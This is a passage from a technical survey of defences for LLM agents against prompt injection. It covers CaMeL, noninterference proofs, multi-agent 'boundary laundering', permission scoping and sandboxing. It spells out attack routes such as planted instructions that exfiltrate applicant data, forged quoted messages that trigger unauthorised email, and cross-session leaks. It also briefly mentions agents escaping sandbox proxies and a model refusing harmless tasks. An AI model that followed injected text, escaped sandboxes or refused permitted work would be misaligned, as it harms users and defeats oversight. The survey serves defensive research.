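Policies depend on accurate tracking, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. One involves a branch that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets `rich` and `tmp` to true. If the account balance is above some threshold, it sets `tmp` to false. Then, if `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. At the end, `rich` is true exactly when the balance is above the threshold. In that case, the line that sets `rich` to false never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark `rich` as secret, and the program can send an email that reveals the high balance.

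CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the interpreter that tracks data. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about a secret, and an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts can extract the rest bit by bit. In another case, inserting untrusted text into a longer string made the text count as trusted.

Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value and the conversation with the model itself carry labels. They proved that it satisfies a form of noninterference, and the proof assistant Lean checked the proof. Roughly, changing the untrusted inputs can't change the trusted outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Since models are random, the theorem compares probability distributions. If a program fails to finish with probability d₁ on one set of untrusted inputs and d₂ on another, the distributions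 of its trusted outputs differ by at most

(d₁ + d₂) / 2

in statistical distance, which is half the sum of the differences in each outcome's probability. With failure rates of 2% and 4%, for example, the distance is at most 0.03. If the program always finishes, the two distributions are identical. Noninterference rules out branch steering wherever the result carries a trusted label. Control-flow integrity doesn't.

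Full noninterference would prevent much useful work, so LLMbda has an explicit "endorse" command that marks chosen untrusted data as acceptable. The planner decides what to endorse before it reads any outside data. FIDES also provides a weaker guarantee than full noninterference. It controls direct data flows, but an observer can still learn something from the order of the agent's tool calls.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 of 48 with them on. Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 36 of 48 with enforcement always on, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The comparison somewhat favors their agent, because it implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data. The 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more.

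### When agents call one another

The argument for control-flow integrity depends on the planner's instruction coming from the user, but a subagent's instruction comes from its parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no security policies configured. An orchestrator delegated work to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants' information. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

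1. The orchestrator's planner wrote a program to get the data, summarise it and have the notification agent send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent ran its query. Its planner never saw the result, so the planted instruction had no effect there.
3. The orchestrator's program had the quarantined model summarise the data. The orchestrator's planner didn't see the result either.
4. The program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
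5. The notification agent's planner read the whole sentence as its user's request, including the planted instruction, and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then emailed the data to the attacker.

Every agent followed its own plan, but untrusted text became a trusted instruction as it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it is an especially clear case of what Anthropic calls trust escalation. A fixed list of permitted addresses would have helped, but a policy based on where the recipient's address came from probably would not have, because the attacker's address now appeared in a program written by the notification agent's own planner.

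Protecting each agent separately still helps. In another known attack, public data leads a database agent to query a private database. The attack requires hijacking the database agent itself, and failed in all five trials with CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then prove that the problem isn't peculiar to their example. They consider agents arranged in a tree, where parents call their children as tools and each child treats its parent as its user. They assume that agents are reasonably flexible:

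- For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes it call the tool and return the result.
- For any two tools it has, some instruction makes it call one and then give the other an input that depends on the result. The two can be the same tool, and subagents count as tools.

One claim is that a system with at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if every agent has it individually.

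Suppose an agent A has access to the untrusted tool. If A has a child, some instruction makes A call the tool and include the result in its instruction to the child. The child's plan then depends on untrusted data. If A has no child, it must have a parent. Some instruction makes the parent call A, receive the tool's result, and call A again with an instruction that includes it. A's own plan then depends on untrusted data. Either way, the whole system's plan depends on untrusted data, which the definition forbids.

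The proof shows only that some dangerous request exists for every such system. Most requests could still be safe, and an orchestrator that sent its subagents only fixed sentences would be safe. But the orchestrator in the example passed one subagent's result to another, which is an ordinary part of delegation.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, removes the second assumption for instructions while still letting agents pass data. Each call to a subagent contains a message for the child's planner and a set of variables that the planner doesn't read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The child's program fetches the variables by name as it runs, along with their tags, so policies can still apply. For example, an invoice orchestrator could tell its payment subagent to "pay the amount in `amount` to the supplier in `supplier`", and a hostile email might change the two values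 but not the instruction.

This restores control-flow integrity because each child's plan again depends only on trusted text. Replacing every subagent call in the orchestrator's program with the subagent's own program, and continuing down the tree, produces a single large plan that the user's request determined. Branch steering remains possible. The argument also requires an interpreter that detects every dependence on a tool's output, but multi-CaMeL's interpreter inherits the flaw with branches that don't run. The proof doesn't cover agents that share memory or message each other freely.

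### Results on MultiAgentDojo

To measure all this, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo. It divides the tools in each AgentDojo environment among two to four subagents and adds an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked task instances for each model and configuration, again without security policies, and measured utility separately on the 97 tasks without attacks. In this table, "each" means that every agent had its own CaMeL protection, and "multi" means multi-CaMeL:

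| Model | Attack success: undefended | Each | Multi | Utility: undefended | Each | Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

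Average attack success fell from 12.9% undefended to 0.2% with each agent protected and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Almost all of the 12.9% comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 was already at 0.0% with no defence, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between strong models. For GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL lowered utility by about 21 percentage points and stopped no attack that the benchmark could detect. The 0.0% result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks to the target found successful injections against every frontier model tested.

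The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745. All of them used boundary laundering, which fits the theory. But the attacks come from AgentDojo and were written for a single agent. An attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target the weak point directly. The three-agent example and the proof are better reasons to separate the channels than these nine attacks.

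Claude Fable 5's utility looks low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps associating the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its utility fell from 91.1% undefended to 84.4% with either form of protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured utility on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four subagents answer questions about industrial equipment. Protecting each agent lowered utility there by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Stronger models tended to lose less, though not consistently. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and Claude Fable 5 about 20.

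Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result made it clear that the task needed an extra step, which the program didn't include. In other cases, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the parent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

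Even some successes look odd. In one run that the researchers present as a completed task, an agent using multi-CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The orchestrator's planner couldn't read the sites, so it wrote the feedback in advance. It praised the "clean design and user-friendly interface" of a site that consisted of two short sentences and a prompt injection.

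### Tasks that need the untrusted data

An agent can write a compliment without reading the untrusted data, but many decisions depend on what the data says. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. If the approval is genuine, the agent should act on it. A defence that blocks all influence from the email will ignore genuine approvals along with forged ones.

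They turn this into a theorem about two situations that look identical to the agent, one where an action is appropriate and one where an attacker has faked the same appearance. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it takes the action with the same probability p in both. It wrongly acts in the fake case with probability p and wrongly refuses in the genuine case with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

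The mathematics is simple, and the disagreement is about how often such pairs occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect them to become common as agents gain autonomy, but say that the theorem doesn't prove this. Any check that distinguishes the two situations removes the problem. For example, if the company records approvals in a database that outsiders can't edit, the agent can check there instead of relying on the email.

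Their experiments don't settle the matter for CaMeL or FIDES, because they tested models and injection detectors, not systems that isolate the planner. In the most striking one, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote emails to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got it to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. The user's request in these scenarios didn't authorise sending anything. Given the same request, a CaMeL planner should write a program that sends no email, and the forged message would never reach the planner. For tasks like these, the experiment is more an argument for isolating the planner than against it.

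The objection is much stronger when the user delegates the decision to the data. If the user says "pay any refund the department head has approved" and the only evidence is in the email, the plan needs a branch that depends on the email, and an attacker can steer it. The two attacks that beat Garby and colleagues' agent worked this way. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. Labels can show that the request came from an untrusted file, but the user's genuine bill would have the same label. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case, while FIDES blocked many such tasks and lost utility as a result.

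How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contained. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are not data-independent, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Some of these data-dependent tasks need only a yes-or-no answer from the data, which FIDES can allow. A program written in advance can handle the invoice agent's daily payments, with a branch for invoices that don't match. A supplier's email announcing a new bank account is harder to handle, because a real announcement and a fraudulent one can look exactly alike. The company needs other evidence, such as a call to the phone number it already has on file.

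## Attack experiments on giving each subtask fewer permissions

If the invoice agent believes a false notice of a new bank account, the damage depends on what it has permission to do next. Narrower permissions reduce what a fooled agent can do, but they don't make the model any harder to fool. Several researchers have tried to measure the size of this reduction, mostly on simulated office and banking tasks.

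### Five ways to narrow permissions

A harness can narrow a subtask's permissions in at least five ways, which can be combined:

- by tool, so that the email subtask has no payment tool;
- by argument, so that the payment tool accepts only certain accounts and amounts;
- by step, so that the payment tool becomes available only once a ledger entry exists;
- by delegation, so that a parent can give a subagent some of its own permissions but never more;
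- by time, so that a credential stops working when the subtask ends.

For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Subtask | Before | After | Credential expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read emails | Every tool | Open one email | When the email has been read |
| Match invoices | Every tool | Look up that supplier's orders | When the match is recorded |
| Update ledger | Every tool | Add one entry, up to the order's amount | When the entry is written |
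| Send payments | Every tool | Pay that entry's amount to the account on record | After one payment |

A hijacked payment subtask can now do little except pay the right supplier the right amount. The matching subtask is still dangerous because it can approve a bill nobody owes.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways of passing narrower credentials down a chain of agents. In one, the centralised method, the parent agent asks a server to issue a narrower credential for the subagent. In the other, which uses credential formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the parent can add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

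*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that access can continue after a token expires, because the token may already have been used to create another or to start a queued job that never checks the original again. Limits can also fail when several agents share a task. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of a user who authorises one purchase. The agent delegates to two subagents, each allowed to buy one item, and they buy two without either exceeding its limit. The remedy is a shared count from which a subagent must reserve an item before buying it.

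Restrictions can also be lost when a policy is converted into a credential. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a policy permits sending one summary to Alice, but the credential made from it grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service could check that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

### Rules on individual tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Forbidding rules take priority, and the check blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then gets an error message explaining the denial, so it can try something else.

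A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can propose changes as results come in. Suppose the first policy allows payments to any account in the supplier records. Once the agent has looked up an order, the model might propose allowing payments only to the supplier on that order, up to $1,500. But a hidden instruction might trick the model into proposing to add the attacker's account.

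An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, distinguishes these two cases. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The solver looks for a call that the new policy P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, then

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and the change takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink, however badly an attacker misleads the model that writes the policy.

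With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same. These results can't be attributed to the solver, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every expansion. Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which reduced attack success to 2.5% without any later changes. Like a plan in CaMeL, the first policy was finished before an attacker could influence it. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this reviewer would have had few updates to review.

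Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task itself needs. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which try to get the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel.

In another test, on a coordinator with six specialised subagents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. However, one policy covered the whole team, so the experiment tested only a boundary around the team. Progent can also give each subagent its own policy, which this experiment did not test.

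### Limits that follow delegation

*Bounded Agents* adds rules for delegation. A subagent's scope specifies which resources, types of action and classes of data it is allowed, and which combinations of actions are forbidden. When a parent delegates, software outside the model limits the subagent to the resources, actions and data that both the parent's scope and the subagent's role allow. The subagent inherits all the parent's forbidden combinations and may get more.

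Each delegation also shrinks the damage budget, by default to 70% of the parent's. If a run starts with a budget of 1.0, its subagents get at most 0.7, which is too little to send one external email, given its illustrative damage score of 0.78.

Forbidden combinations address harm that arises only when permissions are used together. An agent that may read confidential files and send external email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. The harness records which types of action have occurred and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair. The invoice company could forbid an agent from both changing a supplier's bank details and making a payment in the same run. The paper proves that if every harmful outcome requires at least one forbidden pair, no sequence of actions the harness permits can produce a harmful outcome.

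This depends on someone listing the right pairs. On InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 data-theft attacks, but 39.9% of them succeeded when one pair was missing. Of the 510 attacks that caused harm directly, 60.4% succeeded even against the full list, because they needed only one action that the agent was already allowed to take. Rules on arguments, like Progent's, could catch some of these.

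The most informative experiment inserts the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate call. This makes compromise certain, so the experiment measures reach directly. In AgentDojo's four environments, 75–100% of attacks aimed at stealing data or money succeeded without the defence, and none did with it. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation attacks, such as creating false calendar events, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. The defence reduced utility by 13.9 percentage points when it refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval.

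*Bounded Agents* also includes a matched comparison with Progent, using the same model and handwritten Progent policies. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, Progent's utility was 59.7% on banking tasks and 88.5% on office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for Bounded Agents. The weighted difference of 1.6 points was within the study's preset two-point margin for equivalence. The comparison used an earlier version of Progent without the solver and did not test model-written policies. It also provides little evidence about delegation. The evidence on delegation comes from the proof and 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, in which the authorisation software always made the expected decision. These scenarios check the software's logic and are much weaker evidence than attacks on a working team of agents would be.

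### Disposable agents

An assistant that persists across tasks accumulates private information and can carry an injected instruction from one task into the next. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the assistant into two kinds of agent. In this design, called AgentSandbox, a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and memory but has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it starts a disposable agent that deals with those services and stops when the task ends.

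The disposable agent starts with no personal information. A component called the data minimiser gives it only what the task seems to need, a firewall checks its messages to and from the outside, and a filter checks its answer before the persistent agent sees it. A flight-booking agent might get the travel dates and a payment card but not the user's social security number. An attacker who hijacks it with a fake airline message can't get the social security number from it, and the hijacked agent soon ceases to exist. But a false answer could still get past the filter and mislead the persistent agent.

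On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentSandbox reduced the average attack success rate across the four environments from 44.4% to 4.3%. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives the undefended average as 58.84%, but their table lists that figure as the average utility under attack.) Utility without attacks was 82.0%, compared with 83.8% for the undefended agent. A simpler defence, which removes whole tools before the task starts, let 8.9% of attacks succeed and reduced utility to 71.2%. The experiment tested all of AgentSandbox's components together, so it doesn't show how much the disposable agents contributed.

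### Predicting what a task needs

Companies often give an agent every permission its role might need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a classifier could choose a smaller set for each task.

The dataset contains 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each has labels for the permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. Noyan weighted these permissions 3, 2 or 1 by severity, for a total of 31. A fairly small language model with 355 million parameters learned from 500 of the tasks and predicted the permissions for the other 100. It granted riskier permissions only when it was more confident. Exposure removed is the weighted share of the 15 permissions that the agent does not receive:

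| Limits applied | Exposure removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Department's role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounts for most of the reduction in permissions. Adding the role limit removed more permissions in only two tasks, both of which needed them. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the smaller model as the classifier, it denied a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the smaller model at the same confidence thresholds.

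The 84.4% measures the permissions removed, by weight, on 600 legitimate tasks. Noyan ran no attacks, so the figure doesn't show what share of attacks would be stopped. The score also rises when a permission that a task needs is removed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. If a task needs only to read the database, which has a weight of 3 out of 31, removing every other permission scores 28/31, or 90%, but doesn't hinder an attacker who needs only that access.

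Better prediction would not remove much more exposure either. With the classifier alone, the average task kept permissions worth 4.89 of the 31 points, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary. Because most of the remaining exposure came from permissions the tasks needed, Noyan recommends splitting up broad permissions, for example by separating access to sensitive and non-sensitive database records.

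### Who sets the permissions

Agents are poor at managing their own privileges under prompt injection. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that had to do this. Attacks succeeded an average of 90.55% of the time against agents that chose one step at a time, and 79.05% against agents that planned first.

A separate classifier is harder to influence because it never communicates with the agent, but it still reads the task description. Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), warns that an attacker who can influence this description can obtain extra permissions, and that the classifier must operate within fixed limits. The danger is probably greater inside a run, where boundary laundering could carry text from a hostile email into the description of a subtask. A harness that sets permissions for each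 subtask would need to base them only on trusted text.

An attacker can't influence a developer's fixed rules during the run, but the developer has to know in advance what each task requires. *OverAct* (2026) found that permission lists for individual tasks reduced unnecessary tool calls without reducing task completion, but notes that developers rarely have this knowledge in practice.

Users can also set permissions, though not conveniently. According to earlier research discussed in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), current systems often make users choose between repeated approvals and an automatic review they can't inspect.

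### Attackers who adapt

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) compares fixed policies with policies selected by a language model, using attackers who knew about the defence. Against correct fixed policies, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four environments. When a model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three environments. The result for fixed policies applies only if someone has already written the correct ones.

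Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent. One told the policy model to allow every tool, another asked it to permit whatever the injected task required, and the third used a program to search for effective attacks. Even with every expansion of permissions approved, attack success rose only slightly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the range reported by Progent's designers as roughly 0.5–4.2%. This is encouraging, but designers may miss weaknesses that an outsider would find.

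In *Bounded Agents*, too, the system's designer wrote the adaptive attacks. One attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the record of past actions resets each session. The invoice agent runs every morning, so a rule against changing bank details and making a payment in the same run would not stop an attacker who changes the details on Monday and waits for Tuesday's payment. The company would need to keep the record between runs or restrict changes to bank details separately.

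Zhang and colleagues' main comparison used a single fixed attack, so AgentSandbox's 4.3% may be optimistic for an attacker who knows how it works.

### What false denials cost

A denial rate can be tolerable for one task but unworkable for a run divided into subtasks. If each of four subtasks independently had a 21% chance of lacking a permission it needed, 61% of runs (1 − 0.79⁴) would meet at least one false denial. At 2% per subtask, about 8% would. Noyan measured whole tasks, so the rate for subtasks could be quite different. In a job that repeats every day, a developer can also correct a false denial once for all later runs.

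Agents often respond to a denial by trying again. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the agents eventually met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 5.5% of cases. Explaining what was missing raised this to 9.1%. Many of the other denials may have been correct, so the low rate doesn't measure lost work. But retries use time and money. *Permission Denied* (2026) found that coding agents that ran into a network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked actions per trial.

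Refusing more calls does not necessarily make an agent safer. *Ajar* (2026) measured both the unnecessary calls that defences allowed and the necessary ones they refused, using 1,432 calls that the agent was entitled to make for its tasks. When Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions, the defence that allowed the fewest unnecessary calls also refused the fewest necessary ones.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested a precise restriction on a chain of three agents with separate contexts. It blocked only the forwarding action that the attacker wanted and left the email tool available. Across 24 pairs of runs with and without the block, utility improved with the block in 12 pairs, the task succeeded both times in nine, and it failed both times in three. The block did not cause any task to fail, but the designers knew in advance exactly which action to forbid.

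An attacker may also try to make a system deny legitimate actions. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a system that learns defensive rules from harmful runs. Direct attempts to corrupt the rules, including forged records of successful attacks, failed. The attack succeeded when it caused a real harmful run, from which the system learned a rule that was too broad. A competitor could conceivably use a similar method to get a supplier's genuine invoices blocked.

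*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested fixed rules on tool arguments in a small experiment on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The rules blocked all seven malicious calls that the agents attempted, but also blocked one legitimate payment to someone the user had never paid before. The invoice company would face the same problem with every new supplier. It could send those payments to an employee for approval and let the agent handle the rest.

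## Attack experiments on sandboxed execution

Rules on tool calls apply only to calls that pass through the harness. Many agents also write and run their own programs, and a running program can open files or contact other computers without making another tool call. If the matching subtask writes a script to parse a supplier's spreadsheet, the harness receives one request to run it and can't easily determine what the script will do. A sandbox limits what the script can do while it runs, whoever decided its contents.

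In experiments, sandboxes have blocked many harmful actions that rules on commands missed. But most of this evidence comes from placing one sandbox around a whole agent, and frontier models can often escape a sandbox with a known flaw.

### Four kinds of sandbox

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main kinds of sandbox differ mostly in which kernel handles these calls.

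The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of process rules. The program runs directly on the host (the computer outside the sandbox), and the host's kernel blocks any system call that the rules forbid. A container also uses the host's kernel, but gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network. gVisor adds a substitute kernel called Sentry, which intercepts system calls and handles them itself. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel, and software called a hypervisor uses processor features to isolate it from the host.

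| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What has to fail | Start-up time | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | Kernel | The rules or the kernel | Under 10 ms | Someone has to write suitable rules |
| Container | Kernel | The container's settings, the software that runs it, or the kernel | Under 100 ms | Needs careful settings and prompt patching |
| gVisor | Hardware, and the kernel beneath Sentry | Sentry | Milliseconds | Some Linux programs don't work, and heavy file or network use is slower |
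| MicroVM | Hardware and hypervisor | The hypervisor or the hardware | 100–500 ms | Needs hardware support and some extra memory |

The gVisor start-up time comes from *microvm vs gvisor*, a comparison by the hosting company Northflank, and the others come from *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide. Start-up times vary by product, and Docker says its own microVMs for agents start "in seconds". Any of the four can also fail because a developer gave the program too much access, such as to a shared folder with passwords in it.

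Developers of open-source agents often use ordinary containers, but security experts advise against relying on them alone. *AI agent sandboxing in 2026* (manveerc) warns that a program that exploits a kernel flaw from one container can compromise all the others on the same host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. gVisor falls between containers and virtual machines. Its weak point, according to *Agent Runtime Isolation*, is that Sentry is itself software that an attacker could compromise.

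### Network allowlists and credentials

A sandbox with unrestricted internet access can still leak every file inside it, so developers often block all outgoing connections except those on an allowlist. The sandboxed program sends its requests to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards them only to approved addresses. The allowlist can be empty for the script that parses a spreadsheet and contain only the order database for the matching subtask.

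An allowlist controls where data goes, but not whose account receives it there. This is how Claude uploaded a user's documents to an attacker's account. The proxy can also have flaws. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes an incident in which agents reached the internet through flaws in their only permitted route. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access after agents in one of its tests acted against real people.

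Passwords and access tokens are safest outside the sandbox. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic reasons that no user, model or attacker can extract credentials that never enter it. The matching subtask's script could send a database query without a password, and the proxy could add the password as the query leaves the sandbox. A hijacked script could still send any query that the proxy accepts, so the proxy might become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, but the attacker couldn't copy the password and use it later from another computer.

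### One sandbox or one per subtask

If each of the invoice agent's subtasks had its own sandbox, a script in the email subtask would have no route to the bank. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, published on gVisor's website, Perot and Chen (2026) demonstrate a similar arrangement. They run three agents, each with its own capabilities, in separate gVisor sandboxes and connect them through a chat server in another sandbox.

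Start-up time is a minor drawback of sandboxing. Four microVMs at half a second each would add two seconds to the morning's run, and a fresh one for each of 200 emails would add 100 seconds if they started one after another. The larger drawback is probably the work of deciding what each sandbox should allow and keeping those settings correct.

Separate sandboxes may still share a weak point. If the four subtasks run in containers on one host, a kernel flaw that lets an attacker out of the email container also exposes the payment container. For that attacker, q in the expected-loss model would be close to 1. Putting all four containers inside one virtual machine protects the company's other computers, but the subtasks still share a kernel. Giving each subtask its own microVM removes the shared kernel, although microVMs on one host still depend on the same hypervisor.

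Sandboxes also don't restrict tools that the harness runs elsewhere, such as the payment tool, so a run divided into subtasks still needs separate permissions and limits on the information passed between them.

### IsolateGPT

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for assistants that use third-party apps, such as an email app and a cloud drive. Each app runs in a separate process with its own model session and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which apps to use, and passes messages between them.

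Suppose a malicious email tells the email app's model to fetch a confidential file from the cloud drive:

1. The email app's model requests help from a file-reading service. It can't contact the cloud drive directly.
2. Ordinary software in the hub checks the format of the request.
3. The hub compares the request with the plan that it made from the user's query before any app ran.
4. The user sees a permission dialog, with a warning if the request doesn't fit the plan.
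5. If the user agrees, the hub passes the request to the cloud drive app. The reply needs permission too.

The user must also approve irreversible actions such as sending an email. A person needs to check free text, but may not need to check some simple data types, such as dates and whole numbers.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on an otherwise similar assistant without isolation, both using GPT-4. They took 1,054 from an existing benchmark and added 544 designed to steal data from the assistant's memory. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always included a warning. The tests stopped at the dialog, so the success rate could be anywhere from zero, if users refused every request, to 7.6%, if they approved every request.

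The results also include something close to a measurement of q in an undivided system. In one group of attacks, the attacker had to get data from one app and then send it out through another. When the first step succeeded, the second succeeded 81.3% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that an instruction that has fooled a model once can fool it again. Models newer than GPT-4 may resist the first step more often, but a shared context still gives an injected instruction repeated chances to work.

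These attacks used prompt injection and didn't try to exploit the operating system, so the separate contexts and the hub's checks probably contributed more than the separate processes did. The experiment didn't test each of these individually.

Isolation also helped in a case with no attacker. A user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The assistant without isolation passed the medical details to the travel app. IsolateGPT tried to share them too, but it needed the user's permission, and the user refused. The travel app then had to ask for the information it was missing.

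The two assistants were equally accurate on ordinary tasks, and both produced correct final results 95% of the time when several apps had to work together. IsolateGPT's performance overhead was under 30% for 75.73% of the queries. Frequent permission requests could be a bigger problem for the invoice agent, which is supposed to run unattended.

Wu and colleagues aim to stop an attack from spreading from one app to another. They don't try to prevent attacks within a single app, so a hostile email can still take over the email app's model and make it misrepresent other emails.

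### A policy gate with and without a sandbox

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Qishuai Jing, 2026) tests more directly what sandboxing adds. It describes a system in which a planner proposes each action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the records. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact file that the gate checked, so an agent can't get a harmless script approved and then replace it.

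The benchmark contains 313 cases:

- 54 legitimate operations;
- 74 openly dangerous ones;
- 122 disguised attempts to get past the rules;
- 31 attempts to alter an action after approval or misuse the approval itself;
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file.

Jing ran the cases on eight versions of the system. The main attack success rate uses 117 of the disguised attempts, because the other five could never have run. These five versions are the most useful to compare:

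| Version | Disguised attempts permitted | Legitimate operations denied |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Same, plus a check for altered files | 30.8% | 0% |
| Same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last two versions differ only in the sandbox, so the sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. It blocked 27 of the 36 attempts that the other defences had permitted. This makes sense because the same harmful command can be written in many ways, and a rule about text may miss some of them, while an operating-system sandbox acts on the operation itself. The check for altered files made no difference to these attempts, but it raised the share of post-approval attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

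Jing also instructed three models to get approval before doing anything dangerous. In a smaller sample, they permitted between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised attempts. These rates make the models look worse than they were, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unattended agent might approve its own request. The table uses the same assumption.

The 7.7% figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from Jing's model of how the sandbox would behave, not from running every case inside it. Jing later ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox, and 66 gave results that could test the model's predictions. Five of those 66 (7.6%) took effect. The closeness to 7.7% is a coincidence, since the model had also predicted that five of the 94 commands would take effect, but none of those were the five that did. For the 66 usable cases, it had predicted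 a rate of only 3.0%.

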